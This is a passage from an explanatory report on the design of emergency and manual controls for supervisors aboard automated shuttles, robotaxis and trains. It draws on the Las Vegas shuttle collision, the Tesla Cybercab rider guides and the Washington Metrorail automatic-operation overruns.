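| Distance needed | about 18 m | about 60 m |

Better brakes cannot make up for the delay in getting the control out of the compartment. Even if the shuttle could stop instantly, it would travel 52 metres before the supervisor could brake. If the obstacle came into view 30 metres ahead, the shuttle would hit it at full speed after 4.3 seconds, while the supervisor was still getting the control out.

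A designer can also rearrange the formula to find the longest delay that a given sight distance allows:

t = d/v − v/2r

For 30 metres, this gives 3.2 seconds. Subtracting the basic 1.5 seconds leaves 1.7 seconds to reach the control, which is enough for a step and a stretch but not for opening a compartment. The company could instead limit the shuttle's speed to about 13 km/h, so that it could stop within 30 metres even with the full 7.5-second delay.

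Engineers use a similar calculation to place guards around industrial machines. In the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the minimum distance between a guard and the hazard is the speed of an approaching person times the system's response time, plus two allowances, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. The standard uses 2 metres per second for arms and 1.6 for walking. Assuming a fast approach is cautious for guards, because the machine must stop before the person reaches it, but optimistic for a supervisor hurrying to a control. At 1.6 metres per second, a supervisor would cross three metres of empty cabin in 1.9 seconds, but squeezing past a wheelchair and seated passengers will take longer.

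### The Las Vegas shuttle collision

On 8 November 2017, a truck reversed into an automated shuttle in Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day of carrying the public. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), gives enough detail to follow the event almost second by second. Most of the figures come from an incident report by Navya, the French company that built the shuttle, and NTSB found that the onboard video confirmed Navya's report.

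The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. It was carrying seven passengers and an attendant from Keolis, the operating company, who had driven motorcoaches for about three years. Shortly after noon it turned onto South 6th Street, where a truck with a 38-foot trailer was backing into an alley.

The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres and tracked it continuously. The shuttle was programmed to stop 3 metres from any obstacle in its path, and it began to slow at 30 metres. When it was 3.1 metres from the truck and had slowed to 0.249 metres per second, the attendant pressed one of the two emergency stop buttons on the wall opposite the doors. He told investigators he did so as a precaution.

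As the truck kept moving toward the shuttle, the attendant and passengers waved at its driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. The truck's right front tyre hit the lower left corner of the shuttle's body eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped.

The truck driver had made deliveries downtown for at least 15 years and had seen the shuttle turn into the street. He assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He watched the parked cars on his left and a pedestrian in the alley, and had just looked back to the right when the truck hit the shuttle. Police cited him for backing into an exit-only alley.

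The attendant could easily reach a stop button, but to sound the horn or drive the shuttle himself, he needed a handheld controller that was in an enclosed space at one end of the passenger compartment. He did not fetch it, and told investigators he had considered switching to manual mode to move the shuttle but had very little time. He also said manual mode was not meant for emergencies. According to NTSB, this limit on manual mode matched Keolis policy.

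That policy is hard to reconcile with what Keolis told NHTSA, the federal regulator, when it applied to import the shuttle. The company assured the agency that trained attendants would always be aboard and positioned to take control if needed, and that the vehicle was fully equipped for manual use. The manual controller was aboard, and the attendant knew how to use it because he regularly drove the shuttle on and off a tow truck with it. But he couldn't get to it quickly, and under company policy he had no reason to try.

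Control centre staff could not have moved the shuttle for him either. Navya's staff in Lyon could watch its cameras. Driving it from France was technically possible, but they did not do it because the network delay made it unsafe.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away for him to finish. It also found that the attendant contributed to the cause by not being in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Keolis then changed its policy to require attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout.

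### What the attendant could have done in eleven seconds

The horn was the most promising option. The truck closed the gap of about 3 metres in 11 seconds, an average of roughly 1 km/h, so it could have stopped almost as soon as its driver braked. NTSB's tests showed that parts of the shuttle were visible from the driver's seat, through the windows and in the right-hand mirrors, so the driver could have seen it if he had looked.

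Whether a horn could have worked in time depends on where the controller was. The table assumes that the attendant needed 2 seconds after the shuttle stopped to see that the truck was still coming and decide to act, and 1 second to operate the horn. It also assumes that the truck driver needed 1.5 seconds to react and 1 second to stop. The times for getting the controller are assumptions too.

| Where the controller is | Time to get it | Truck stops after | Result |
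|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging round the attendant's neck | 0.5 s | 6 s | 5 s to spare |
| On a hook within arm's length | 1.5 s | 7 s | 4 s to spare |
| In an unlocked compartment at the end of the cabin | 6 s | 11.5 s | Too late by half a second |
| Behind a panel held by four screws | 30 s | 35.5 s | Far too late |

The last row comes from an owner's manual that Navya (2019) issued fourteen months after the collision. To use the controller, the operator had to undo four screws, lift a panel and take the controller out of the space that held the computers, then put everything back. The 2017 shuttle may have been different, but if it had the same panel, the attendant was right not to try to get the controller out.

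A louder warning might still have failed. A camera inside the shuttle recorded an auditory signal before the crash that NTSB investigators did not identify. It could have been the truck's reversing alarm, which worked when they inspected it. But according to the 2019 manual, a shuttle in automatic mode sounds its horn every ten seconds while it waits for an obstacle to clear. If the 2017 shuttle did this too, the truck driver may already have ignored the horn or thought it came from another vehicle. A person sounding the horn continuously would probably have been harder to ignore.

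Reversing the shuttle would have been much harder, even with the controller in hand. The attendant would have had to switch to manual mode, check that nothing was close behind and then back away with seven passengers aboard. He had also just pressed the emergency stop. Under the 2019 procedure, an operator may rearm the button only once the situation is safe, and must then wait a few seconds. It would not have been safe with a truck approaching. Pressing the stop made almost no difference at that speed, since the shuttle was about ten centimetres from where it would have stopped anyway.

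The attendant could have gained more by pressing the same button earlier. If the shuttle was travelling at 15 km/h when it began to slow, and slowed evenly, it took about 13 seconds to cover the 27 metres to its stopping point. An emergency stop halfway through would have left the truck far more room. The button was within his reach, but he would have had to foresee that 3 metres was too little while the automation appeared to be handling the truck correctly. He had no clear reason to use the horn until the shuttle had stopped and the truck kept moving.

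NTSB's discussion gives the horn as its example of what the attendant could not easily use, while its finding on the cause refers to manual control. On this shuttle, the same device controlled the horn and the driving, so both were hard to use for the same reason. A separate horn button on the wall beside the emergency stop would have let the attendant warn the truck driver without taking manual control. Navya's 2019 manual does list the touchscreen on that wall as another way to sound the horn.

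### Fixed, duplicated, worn and handheld controls

No single arrangement suits every supervisor.

| Arrangement | Seated supervisor | Standing or walking supervisor | Vehicle with two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one station | Quick, and the hand learns where it is | Quick only beside the station | May be behind the supervisor after a change of direction |
| Duplicated around the vehicle | Useful mainly as a backup | Quick near any copy | Works well, with a set at each end |
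| Worn on the body | Quick, but bulky in the lap | Quick anywhere, but heavy | Goes where the supervisor goes |
| Handheld, in an open holder | Quick if the holder is beside the seat | Depends on the distance to the holder | Needs a holder at each end, or a carrying rule |

A fixed control suits a supervisor who stays in one place. The supervisor learns to reach for it by habit, it doesn't swing about when the vehicle brakes, and nobody can leave it behind. Schrank and colleagues recommend an adjustable seat like a bus driver's, partly because designers can then arrange the controls around a known posture. The drawback is that the supervisor can do little for passengers without leaving the seat. One of the three German projects had a fixed station but no seat, so its operators lost much of the benefit.

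In the other two projects, operators wore a controller round the neck. One project used a Navya shuttle, the same make as in Las Vegas, and steered it with an Xbox game controller, which its operators gave the highest possible rating. In the other, the joystick sat on a heavy control box and got only an average rating, perhaps because of the strain on neck and shoulders. Each project had only three operators and the vehicles differed, so the ratings are weak evidence about wearing controls in general. They do suggest that weight matters, and they show that operators of a Navya shuttle could work all shift with the controller on them.

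A worn control also has to work whichever way the supervisor is facing. On a shuttle that drives in either direction, pushing the joystick forward could move the vehicle towards the wearer's back. Navya warns in its manual that the last direction the shuttle drove in automatic mode affects manual driving. A supervisor who picks up the controller in a hurry might therefore drive the wrong way, which is another reason to treat reversing as a last resort.

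Duplicating controls matters most on trains, where the supervisor may be a long walk from the nearest one. In a hypothetical 60-metre train, a supervisor who is equally likely to be anywhere along it has to walk 30 metres on average to a control at one end. At 1.4 metres per second this takes 21 seconds, during which a train travelling at 40 km/h covers about 240 metres. A control at each end halves the average walk. Four controls, each in the middle of a 15-metre stretch, reduce it to less than 4 metres, which takes under 3 seconds. With n controls placed this way along a train of length L, the average walk is L/(4n) and the longest is L/(2n). Crowded aisles slow the supervisor down, which strengthens the case for more controls.

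Each duplicate control needs maintenance and is another one that a passenger could press. If a stop has to be reset at the control that triggered it, staff must also find out which one was used. This is a reason to duplicate only urgent, simple controls, such as the stop, and to keep the rest in one place.

Practice can help attendants use a handheld controller faster, but it can't shorten the time a compartment takes to open. Mcity (2018), a partnership at the University of Michigan that ran two Navya shuttles on campus, gave each attendant at least three two-hour sessions of manual driving before they worked on the route. Attendants then had to practise manual driving on a closed track at least once a quarter. Such practice should start with the controller where the attendant normally keeps it, so that it also tests reach.

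### Accidental operation and passenger misuse

Controls that are easier to reach are also easier to press by mistake. One of the German operators frequently hit the emergency button with an elbow because the button was in the way of normal movements. Schrank and colleagues point out that such a press might alert the control centre or even the emergency services. Pressing the button also brakes the shuttle hard. Navya warns in its manual that passengers must hold on tight throughout the journey in case of an emergency stop. In Detroit, an emergency stop by the automation threw a standing passenger off balance and caused minor injuries, even though the passenger was gripping a support ring. Mcity told the university's bus drivers not to follow its shuttles too closely because they can stop quickly.

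The usual ways of preventing accidental presses differ greatly in how much they delay the supervisor. If a hinged cover adds half a second to every press, it adds 3.5 metres to the stopping distance at 25 km/h. Moving the button out of the elbow's path may add much less delay. With the illustrative constants for Fitts's law, even doubling the button's distance from the hand adds 0.1 seconds, or 0.7 metres. A raised collar that blocks an elbow but lets a palm or finger through might add almost no delay. It makes sense to try moving the button or adding a collar before fitting a cover.

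Collins's experiment with the robot pendants offers little help here, because he measured only how quickly the men could press the emergency stop deliberately. He recommended putting it on the same face as the other keys, where they reached it fastest, but a large raised button among keys that people use all day may also be the easiest to hit by accident. A shuttle company would need to record both deliberate press times and accidental presses during ordinary service.

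The more harm an accidental press could do, the more protection a control needs. A blast of the horn is harmless, so the horn can be exposed. An accidental stop is a nuisance that occasionally injures someone, which justifies careful placement but not a lock. Unintended movement is much worse, because the shuttle might drive into a person or traffic. The same goes for a door that opens while the vehicle is moving. On Navya's shuttles, the inside door buttons work only once the shuttle has stopped, a safeguard that doesn't delay the supervisor when the doors are needed at a standstill.

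Passengers complicate the choice of where to put controls. The Navya manual allows anyone aboard to press the emergency stop, which is sensible because a passenger may see a danger that the attendant has missed, or the attendant may have collapsed. However, curious or mischievous passengers will sometimes stop the shuttle unnecessarily. Passengers should not be able to use a controller that drives the shuttle, which may be why it was behind a panel. A locked compartment keeps them from reaching it, but also makes it harder for the attendant to reach.

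A quicker way to keep passengers from driving the vehicle is for the attendant to wear the controller, or to carry a key or electronic badge that lets the controller work only when the attendant is nearby. According to the NTSB, the Las Vegas controller already required the operator to hold down a button while driving, and releasing the button applied the emergency brake. This protects against a dropped controller, but not against a passenger who picks it up and works out which buttons to press.

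Keolis's new policy let the attendant reach the horn and the manual controls in a second or two, but it also made it more likely that a passenger could reach them, if the attendant put the controller down on a seat. Wearing the controller would keep it within the attendant's reach and away from passengers.

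## Labels, coding and feedback

Even if the Las Vegas attendant had been holding the shuttle's controller, he would have had to find the horn among the buttons for opening the doors, cutting the propulsion and applying the emergency brake. A label helps by identifying a control in words or symbols. Coding makes controls differ in colour, shape, position or feel, so that the supervisor can tell them apart without reading. After the supervisor presses a button, feedback shows whether the vehicle accepted the command.

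### What a label has to tell

A supervisor in a hurry needs to know what a control does, how to work it and what state the vehicle will be in afterwards. Most labels only name a function. A button marked STOP, for example, doesn't show whether the vehicle will halt immediately or pull over at a kerb, whether the user should push, hold or twist the button, or whether the vehicle will set off again by itself.

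People also interpret labels based on the controls they have used before. On many city buses, passengers press a button marked STOP to ask the driver to pull in at the next stop. A passenger who expects the same on an automated shuttle could press the emergency stop and throw standing passengers off balance.

An urgent control needs a label of two or three words that name the result, such as "Stop in Lane" on the touchscreen of Tesla's first robotaxis. A longer label would be clearer, but at four words a second, twelve words take 3 seconds to read, during which a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h covers 21 metres. The control's shape can suggest how to move it, since people naturally slap a large mushroom-shaped button. Reset instructions can go on a plate beside the control, because the supervisor reads them in training or after the vehicle has stopped.

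The letters also have to be big enough. Ergonomists commonly recommend characters that span at least 20 minutes of arc (a third of a degree) at the eye. The height this requires is

h = 2d tan(θ/2)

where d is the viewing distance and θ is the angle. A driver 70 centimetres from the dashboard needs letters about 4 millimetres high, but an attendant standing 2 metres from a wall panel needs 12. A shuttle builder who copies labels from a car may make them far too small.

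### Coding by position, shape, feel and colour

Positioning controls well can prevent errors without written labels. In *A Reaction Time Study of Four Control-Display Linkages*, Chapanis and Lindenbaum (1959) asked people to operate the burners of mock stoves whose controls sat in a row along the front. Nobody made a mistake in 1,200 trials when the burners were staggered so that each lined up with its own control. With the burners in the usual square, three orders of controls produced 76, 116 and 129 errors, or between 6 and 11 percent of trials.

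The same principle suggests putting the front door's button towards the front of a train and the rear door's towards the rear. The principle is harder to apply on a shuttle that drives in either direction. An attendant facing a panel on the side wall has the front of the shuttle on the left on one trip and on the right on the next, so the turn-signal buttons don't line up with any fixed direction.

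The shape and feel of a control matter more to a supervisor than to a machine operator, because the supervisor's eyes should be on the road. Aircraft designers make the landing-gear knob look like a wheel and the flap knob like a piece of wing, so pilots can recognise them by touch. A shuttle controller could have a domed horn button and a ridged door button.

Supervisors can recognise a colour quickly, but only if they look at the control in decent light. About one man in twelve also has trouble telling some colours apart, most often reds and greens. If the stop and start buttons are identical except that one is red and the other green, some supervisors will have to remember which is on the left.

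### What the standards require

The emergency stop has the best-known colour code. In the 2015 edition of ISO 13850, as quoted in IDEC's *ISO13850*, the actuator (the part the user presses) must be red, and any background behind it must be yellow as far as practicable. Neither should carry text or symbols.

IDEC, which makes these switches, explains that text is discouraged because machine operators speak many languages and someone who cannot read the words may hesitate. The company also expects people to react faster to the colours than to words they can read, though it offers no measurements. An arrow showing which way to twist the button to reset it must be nearly the same colour as the button, because a panicking user might otherwise take it as an instruction to twist instead of push.

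A colour code without a text label works only if no other control looks the same. *In Compliance Magazine* reproduces a clause that reserves red on yellow for emergency stops. According to Pilz's *What colour must an area stop pushbutton be?*, an ordinary stop button should preferably be black, grey or white, and must never have the emergency stop's colours. On a shuttle, this would mean a red button on a yellow background for the emergency stop and a labelled button in a different colour for a moderate stop or a hold.

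ISO 13850 also covers handheld controllers that can be unplugged or that work by radio. Someone could press a normal-looking stop button on a controller that is switched off, so the machine must always have at least one working emergency stop. The maker must also prevent confusion, for example with a button that lights up red only when active, an automatic cover, or proper storage for the unused controller. DGUV's *IFA position on active and inactive emergency stop devices*, from a German workplace safety institute, warns that the lamps in lit buttons dim with age and the transparent plastic clouds over.

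The rules for road vehicles cover more controls but were written for vehicles with a driver. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 101 (FMVSS 101), the US rule, applies to passenger cars, multipurpose passenger vehicles, trucks and buses, according to eCFR's *Standard No. 101; Controls and displays*. Its tables list familiar equipment, such as lamps and wipers, and the symbol or word required for each item. The label must be on the control or right next to it, with no other control in between, and its colour must stand out from the background. Manufacturers may use any symbol or word for controls that are not in the tables. The tables do not include an emergency stop for an automated driving system, so "STOP", "HALT" or a picture of a hand would be acceptable.

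The standard defines a control as the hand-operated part that "the driver" uses to change what the vehicle does. Its requirement that controls be operable is written for a driver wearing a seat belt, not a standing attendant. NHTSA's 2026 brake proposal has a similar gap, because an attendant who stands all shift has no designated seating position. Crowell explains that the brake warning lamp in a vehicle without manual controls would have to be visible from every such position.

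UN Regulation 121 is the equivalent in much of the rest of the world. According to EUR-Lex, it covers vehicles of categories M and N, which are broadly passenger and goods vehicles with at least four wheels. Regulators are now adapting it to automation. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal that went to the UN's vehicle forum for review in June 2026. An April draft would have exempted automated vehicles with no manual mode on board. If a vehicle had a manual mode that did not use a driver's seat, its maker could have followed alternative requirements after showing that they were equally safe. That would suit a shuttle with a handheld controller, although each maker would have to justify its own buttons.

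| Rule | Applies to | Main requirement | Gap for onboard supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Machinery | Red emergency stop on yellow, without text | Does not cover other controls |
| FMVSS 101 | US cars, multipurpose vehicles, trucks and buses | Set symbols or words for listed controls | Leaves labels for automation controls to the maker |
| UN Regulation 121 | Vehicle categories M and N | Location, identification, colour and lighting of hand controls | Handheld controls used away from a driver's seat |

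None of them applies to trains. NHTSA allowed the Las Vegas shuttle in as a temporary import, although it did not meet all the US standards. According to NTSB, one condition was that labels inside and outside the shuttle warn people of this. No federal rule specified what its emergency stop should look like.

### Feedback that the vehicle accepted the command

A click shows the supervisor that the button moved, but not that the vehicle received the command, since a wireless controller with a flat battery still clicks. The vehicle's computer can confirm receipt with a tone or lamp, and the supervisor then feels the vehicle slow down.

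In the ladder example, the attendant who pressed the wrong red button lost 1.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the brakes to respond. Suppose the panel had immediately announced "alarm silenced", and the attendant had needed only 0.6 seconds to hear this and press the other button. The brakes would have taken hold at 3.6 seconds instead of 4.5, just within the time budget of 3.75 seconds. The shuttle would have stopped about 75 centimetres short of the ladder, even with unlabelled buttons.

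Feedback matters even more when the supervisor cannot feel the vehicle respond. The Las Vegas attendant pressed the emergency stop when the shuttle was barely moving, so he would have felt very little braking. NTSB reported that the button switched off the motor, applied three types of brakes and turned on flashing hazard signals. People outside could have inferred from the flashing that the shuttle had stopped deliberately, and with a matching lamp beside the button, the attendant would know that the press had worked.

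The wording should distinguish a request from its result. "Stop requested" means that the supervisor should keep watching and be ready to try something else, while "Stopped, brakes on" means that they can turn to the passengers. If the vehicle displays the second message as soon as somebody presses the button, the supervisor may look away too early.

### The Cybercab's STOP button and door lever

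Tesla's Cybercab is a good test of these ideas because its *Rider Guide* (2026), published on 4 September, describes in detail what each control does. The controls are for passengers, who have had no training.

| Control | What a rider might expect | What it does during a ride |
|---|---|---|
| "Pull Over" on the touchscreen | The car pulls over | The car stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can |
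| STOP button between the ceiling lamps | The car stops at once | Requests a pull-over, ends the ride and calls support staff |
| Light pull on the door lever | The door opens | Does not stop the ride |
| Full pull on the door lever | The door opens | Releases the door and stops the car in its lane, or may start a pull-over at high speed |

To stop the car as quickly as possible, a rider in imminent danger has to pull the door lever all the way up, but nothing about a door lever suggests braking. The control marked STOP is slower. Someone who sees the car heading for a cyclist will probably press STOP, and the car may then continue towards a convenient kerb.

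The instructions are also inconsistent. Tesla's cabin overview reserves the STOP button for emergencies, but the emergency chapter also offers it for situations that are not immediately dangerous. A warning later on the same page says not to use "these methods" without immediate danger, which might mean only the lever or every method on the page, including the ordinary Pull Over icon. The doors chapter reserves a full pull of the lever for a car that has lost power, while the emergency chapter recommends it in imminent danger.

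Tesla tells riders to pull the lever if the car does not stop after a pull-over request, but does not say how long to wait. For the first few seconds, a car that missed the request behaves like one that is still looking for a place to stop. A rider who waits 5 seconds at 50 km/h travels 69 metres before trying the lever. A message such as "Pulling over after the junction" would make clear that the car had received the request. The call to support staff may also do this, once somebody answers.

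It is reasonable for the lever to work differently at high speed, because stopping in a highway lane is dangerous. But the guide does not give the speed at which the response changes, and riders are not used to checking a speedometer, so they have little to help them guess. An indicator beside the lever showing which response is available would be more useful than a printed warning.

The seat belt also works as an unlabelled intervention control. According to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for firefighters and other rescuers, the car should stop driving itself and park if a passenger unbuckles. Riders learn only that the car might pull over or cancel the trip if they use the belt improperly. A rider who briefly unbuckles to reach a bag could accidentally end the journey.

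A control's label should name its result, so a button that requests a pull-over should be marked PULL OVER, whoever uses it. The guide is much weaker evidence of how trained staff would perform, because a safety monitor could learn in a minute what the STOP button does and could practise the full pull until it became automatic. The guide's flaws also don't show how often riders choose wrongly. To measure that, Tesla would need records of real rides or a test with new passengers.

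### Mode errors and the Navya controller

A mode error occurs when someone takes an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. The psychologist Donald Norman made the term well known in the early 1980s. A familiar example is typing a password with caps lock on. The typist presses the right keys, but the letters are entered in the wrong case.

The Cybercab's door lever can cause mode errors because a light pull opens the door when the car has parked but not during the ride. Its hazard lamps can mislead people outside. In a plan for emergency services quoted in The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*, Tesla explains that the lamps flash at about twice the normal rate when the autonomous mode is disabled. But they flash at the normal rate when the car is picking up passengers by itself and when a person is driving it normally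 with the hazard lamps on. A firefighter who sees normal flashing therefore can't tell whether the automation might move the car.

The Navya shuttle's handheld controller was used both to switch modes and to drive the shuttle. The NTSB describes its main functions, based on Navya's training booklet.

| What the attendant does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Presses "operator presence" | The shuttle enters manual mode |
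| Releases the green X in the centre | The emergency brake comes on |
| Presses "standby" | Propulsion is disabled |
| Presses "operator presence" and "autonomous drive" | The shuttle returns to autonomous mode |
| Presses both turn-signal buttons | The hazard lamps come on |

Some of the shuttle's controls are sensibly designed. The attendant presses one button to take control but two to give it up, so an accidental press is less likely to start automated driving. The release-to-brake button also stops the shuttle if the attendant collapses.

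The labels are less helpful. "Operator presence" describes the attendant and doesn't show that pressing the button changes who is driving. The button is also part of the command for returning to autonomous mode. Suppose an attendant has steered round a parked van and tries to return to autonomous mode, but the press on "autonomous drive" doesn't register. The shuttle stays in manual mode. The attendant thinks the shuttle is driving itself and lets go of the green X, and the emergency brake comes on. A standing passenger could fall, though nobody outside is in danger. "MANUAL" and "AUTO" would be clearer labels, and a lamp on the controller showing the current mode would let the attendant check before letting go.

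The green X also works the opposite way from most buttons, because the attendant brakes by letting go of it. Green usually means go or safe, and nothing on the button shows what happens on release. Frightened people sometimes tighten their grip instead of letting go. For this reason, many industrial robots have a three-position switch that allows movement only while the operator holds it halfway, so either letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot. A shuttle controller could use the same kind of switch.

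The label "Standby" does not make clear what happens to the brakes. Cutting propulsion alone does not hold a vehicle on a slope, but an attendant might expect a shuttle on standby to stay where it is. The manual could state the button's stop category, and a label such as "MOTOR OFF" would at least not suggest that the shuttle is secure.

Steering also has a hidden mode, because the last direction of automatic travel affects how the shuttle responds to manual commands. Before the shuttle moves, an arrow on the controller's display or lamps at the cabin's current front end would show the attendant which way it will go.

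### The Cybercab's on-screen joystick

On 7 September 2026, four days after the Cybercab entered service, a rider named Matthew Skrzypczak posted a video of a joystick on the car's touchscreen. According to Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab has a hidden virtual joystick to drive it manually* (2026), the left half of the screen also had buttons for opening the doors and calling support, and a prompt to close the doors. The right half showed views from the car's cameras.

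Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) reports that a second rider, David Moss, saw the same screen, and that neither man could move the car with it. The videos show that the screen exists, but not how the car responds to it or how fast it can go, so the headline goes further than the evidence.

Tesla's documents support the idea of a manual mode. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* quotes the company's manual as saying that people can sometimes move a working car "with onboard vehicle controls". Tesla's *Cybercab rescue sheet* tells uniformed responders to request control from the company's support staff if they need to move the car briefly. They would probably then use the joystick. Moss guessed that employees use it at charging stations, which is also plausible.

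The joystick may work well, but the screen those riders saw had serious feedback problems. It showed a large driving control that apparently did nothing, like an inactive emergency stop that still looks active. The side-camera pictures also appeared to have frozen at a charging station the car had already left. With frozen pictures, a person using the joystick could see an empty space beside the car when a child is standing there. At 5 km/h, a picture 2 seconds old shows the view from 2.8 metres back. The screen should show how old each picture is, or blank it when it stops updating, and the car should not move until the pictures are current.

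### Touchscreens and physical controls

In *Physical buttons outperform touchscreens in new cars, test finds*, the Swedish car magazine Vi Bilägare (2022) timed drivers performing four groups of tasks, such as adjusting the heating and tuning the radio, at 110 km/h on an airfield. The drivers had time to get used to each car beforehand. In a 2005 Volvo with physical buttons, the tasks took 10 seconds, and the car travelled 306 metres in that time. Results varied widely among eleven modern cars. The tasks took longest in an MG, which travelled 1,372 metres in the 44.9 seconds needed to complete them.

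The test took less than 14 seconds in two of the modern cars even though they had touchscreens, so the number of menus and the layout probably explain much of the difference. Because the test also compared whole dashboards and involved no emergencies, it is weak evidence about a single large stop icon that is always on the screen. A supervisor might tap such an icon nearly as fast as they could press a button, if they were looking at it.

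The main difficulty with touchscreens is that supervisors have to look at them. A supervisor can find a physical button by its edges and press it while watching a pedestrian, but a touchscreen has no edges to feel. Braking and bumps make small targets harder to hit, and the supervisor may have to look back at the screen to check that the tap registered.

Touchscreens also depend on electrical power and working software. Tesla warns rescuers that the Cybercab's screen may not work after a collision because the low-voltage power has failed. The door lever's mechanical release works without that power, but may not work properly if the door is damaged. Attendants should have a control that works without the screen so that they can let passengers out in an emergency, such as smoke in the cabin.

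The advantage of screens is that their labels can change with the mode. An icon could read "Take over" while the automation is driving and "Return to automatic" afterwards, and disappear when neither is possible. It could also switch to a language that the supervisor reads more easily. FMVSS 101 allows controls to share a display in this way, as long as the top layer identifies every system that the driver can operate from it. A reasonable division for a shuttle is to put the stop, horn and door release on physical controls and leave settings, route information and recovery steps to the screen.

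Tesla makes a similar distinction. According to its guide for rescuers, the company fits some Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals for testing and validation, but the passenger version has neither.

### Whether training makes labels unnecessary

For controls in daily use, labelling matters much less to attendants than to passengers, because attendants learn the buttons through practice. An attendant who opens the doors sixty times a shift doesn't read the label, and would soon learn a badly named button. Similarly, people drive cars for years without looking at the symbol on the horn.

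Even trained people confuse controls. After the Second World War, Fitts and Jones (1947) collected accounts of 460 errors from military pilots for *Analysis of Factors Contributing to 460 "Pilot-Error" Experiences in Operating Aircraft Controls*. In half of them, the pilot had mistaken one control for another. Some had confused the flap and landing gear controls, which were often similar, close together and placed differently in different aircraft. Because the researchers collected only errors, the figure does not show how often pilots confused controls, but the accounts do show that pilots made such mistakes despite their training and the risk to their own lives.

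Experts can make mode errors too. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators could not establish exactly why it descended so fast. One leading explanation is that the crew entered "3.3" to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute, while the autopilot was in a mode where that entry meant 3,300 feet a minute. The display looked almost the same in both modes. Airbus later changed it to show vertical speed with four digits, so that pilots could distinguish it from an angle.

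The objection is weakest for the controls that matter most in an emergency. An attendant may press the horn every day but the emergency stop only once a year, and may go months without restoring autonomous mode by hand. Skills used this rarely fade, as Bainbridge argued. Attendants also move between vehicles. Someone who learned that the left-hand button stops one model may press the same place on another without thinking, and more practice on the first model strengthens that habit.

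A company can check its labels cheaply by asking people who have never seen the vehicle to point to the control they would use in a described situation and say what they expect to happen next. It can then repeat the test with attendants several months after their training, with a time limit and the vehicle in different modes. The group must be large enough to reveal uncommon mistakes. If 20 people all choose correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, since at that rate a group of 20 has about a 5 percent chance of making no errors. With 60 people and no errors, the limit is 5 percent. Even that may be too high for a rarely used emergency control, so a perfect score in a small test is a poor reason to leave two similar buttons side by side.

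## Procedures for intervening and for bypassing a safeguard

Attendants need to know when to use each control as well as what it does. The Las Vegas attendant had to judge for himself whether a truck backing towards him justified using the emergency stop.

A usable intervention rule has four parts: a cue the supervisor can see or hear, a threshold that separates trouble from normal running, an action, and the authority to take that action without asking anyone. For that truck, a company could have written: "If a vehicle less than 20 metres ahead is reversing towards you, press the emergency stop. Call the control centre afterwards." Assuming the shuttle was slowing evenly from 15 km/h, the attendant needed 1.5 seconds to act, and the brakes worked at 3 m/s², the shuttle would have stopped about 13 metres from the truck instead of 3. The truck, at its average speed of roughly 1 km/h, would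 have taken about 48 seconds to close that gap instead of 11.

The instruction "Intervene if necessary" specifies an action but no cue or threshold for taking it, so the supervisor has to decide on both in the few seconds available. Often nobody can tell whether an intervention is necessary until it is too late to make one. The supervisor can also be blamed either way, for delaying the service needlessly if they stop the vehicle and nothing happens, or for failing to do their job if they don't stop it and it hits something.

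No list of rules can cover everything that happens on a street or a railway. A company can still list situations in which attendants must stop, and tell them that they may stop in any other situation that worries them.

Rules that limit when a supervisor may intervene are harder to write. Sometimes the automation performs better without intervention, and the company wants a threshold below which nobody intervenes. Washington's Metrorail tried to write such a rule in December 2024.

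### The Washington station overruns

According to Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025), Metrorail had automatic train operation (ATO) from its launch in 1976 but shut it off in 2009 after a fatal collision in which ATO turned out not to be a factor. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority, which runs the network, restored ATO on the Red Line on 15 December 2024. Operators stayed in the cab, now mainly as onboard supervisors.

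Trains soon began to miss their stopping points. Each platform has a marker where the front of an eight-car train should stop. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the network's independent safety overseer, counts a stop beyond that marker as a station overrun if the train can't serve the platform (WMSC, 2026). Most trains are eight cars long and fill the whole platform. The commission worries that an overrunning train could hit track workers or leave passengers unable to get out onto the platform in an emergency.

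The Red Line had 133 overruns by late January 2025, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). Trains also stopped short of the marker and entered stations faster than the permitted 42 mph.

WMATA suspected that operators were causing some of the overruns with two buttons, ATO Stop and Cancel Station Stop. Cancel Station Stop overrides the automatic system and can make a train run past the station, according to WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). Presumably, an operator who thought the train was coming in too fast pressed ATO Stop, which replaced a well-timed automatic stop with one that came too late.

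On 31 December a WMATA directive prohibited operators from pressing the cancel button. They could press ATO Stop only if the train had lost its programmed station stop (the automatic braking sequence for the platform) or was travelling faster than 20 mph at the 150-foot marker. This rule is far better than "intervene if necessary" because an operator can check the speed at a fixed place without calling anyone.

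### What the 20 mph threshold demands

The commission's inspection report does not explain what the 150 feet is measured from. If it is the distance left to the stopping point, the stopping-distance formula gives the braking rate the train needs:

r = v² / 2d

A train travelling at 20 miles an hour (8.94 m/s) needs a deceleration r of about 0.87 m/s² to stop at a marker 150 feet (45.7 metres) away. If the operator takes one second to act, the train covers 8.9 metres in that time and must stop in the remaining 36.8 metres, which requires 1.09 m/s², a quarter more. If the brakes supply only 0.87 m/s², the train stops almost 9 metres past the marker.

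| Speed at the marker | Braking needed at once | Braking needed after a 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 0.49 m/s² | 0.58 m/s² |
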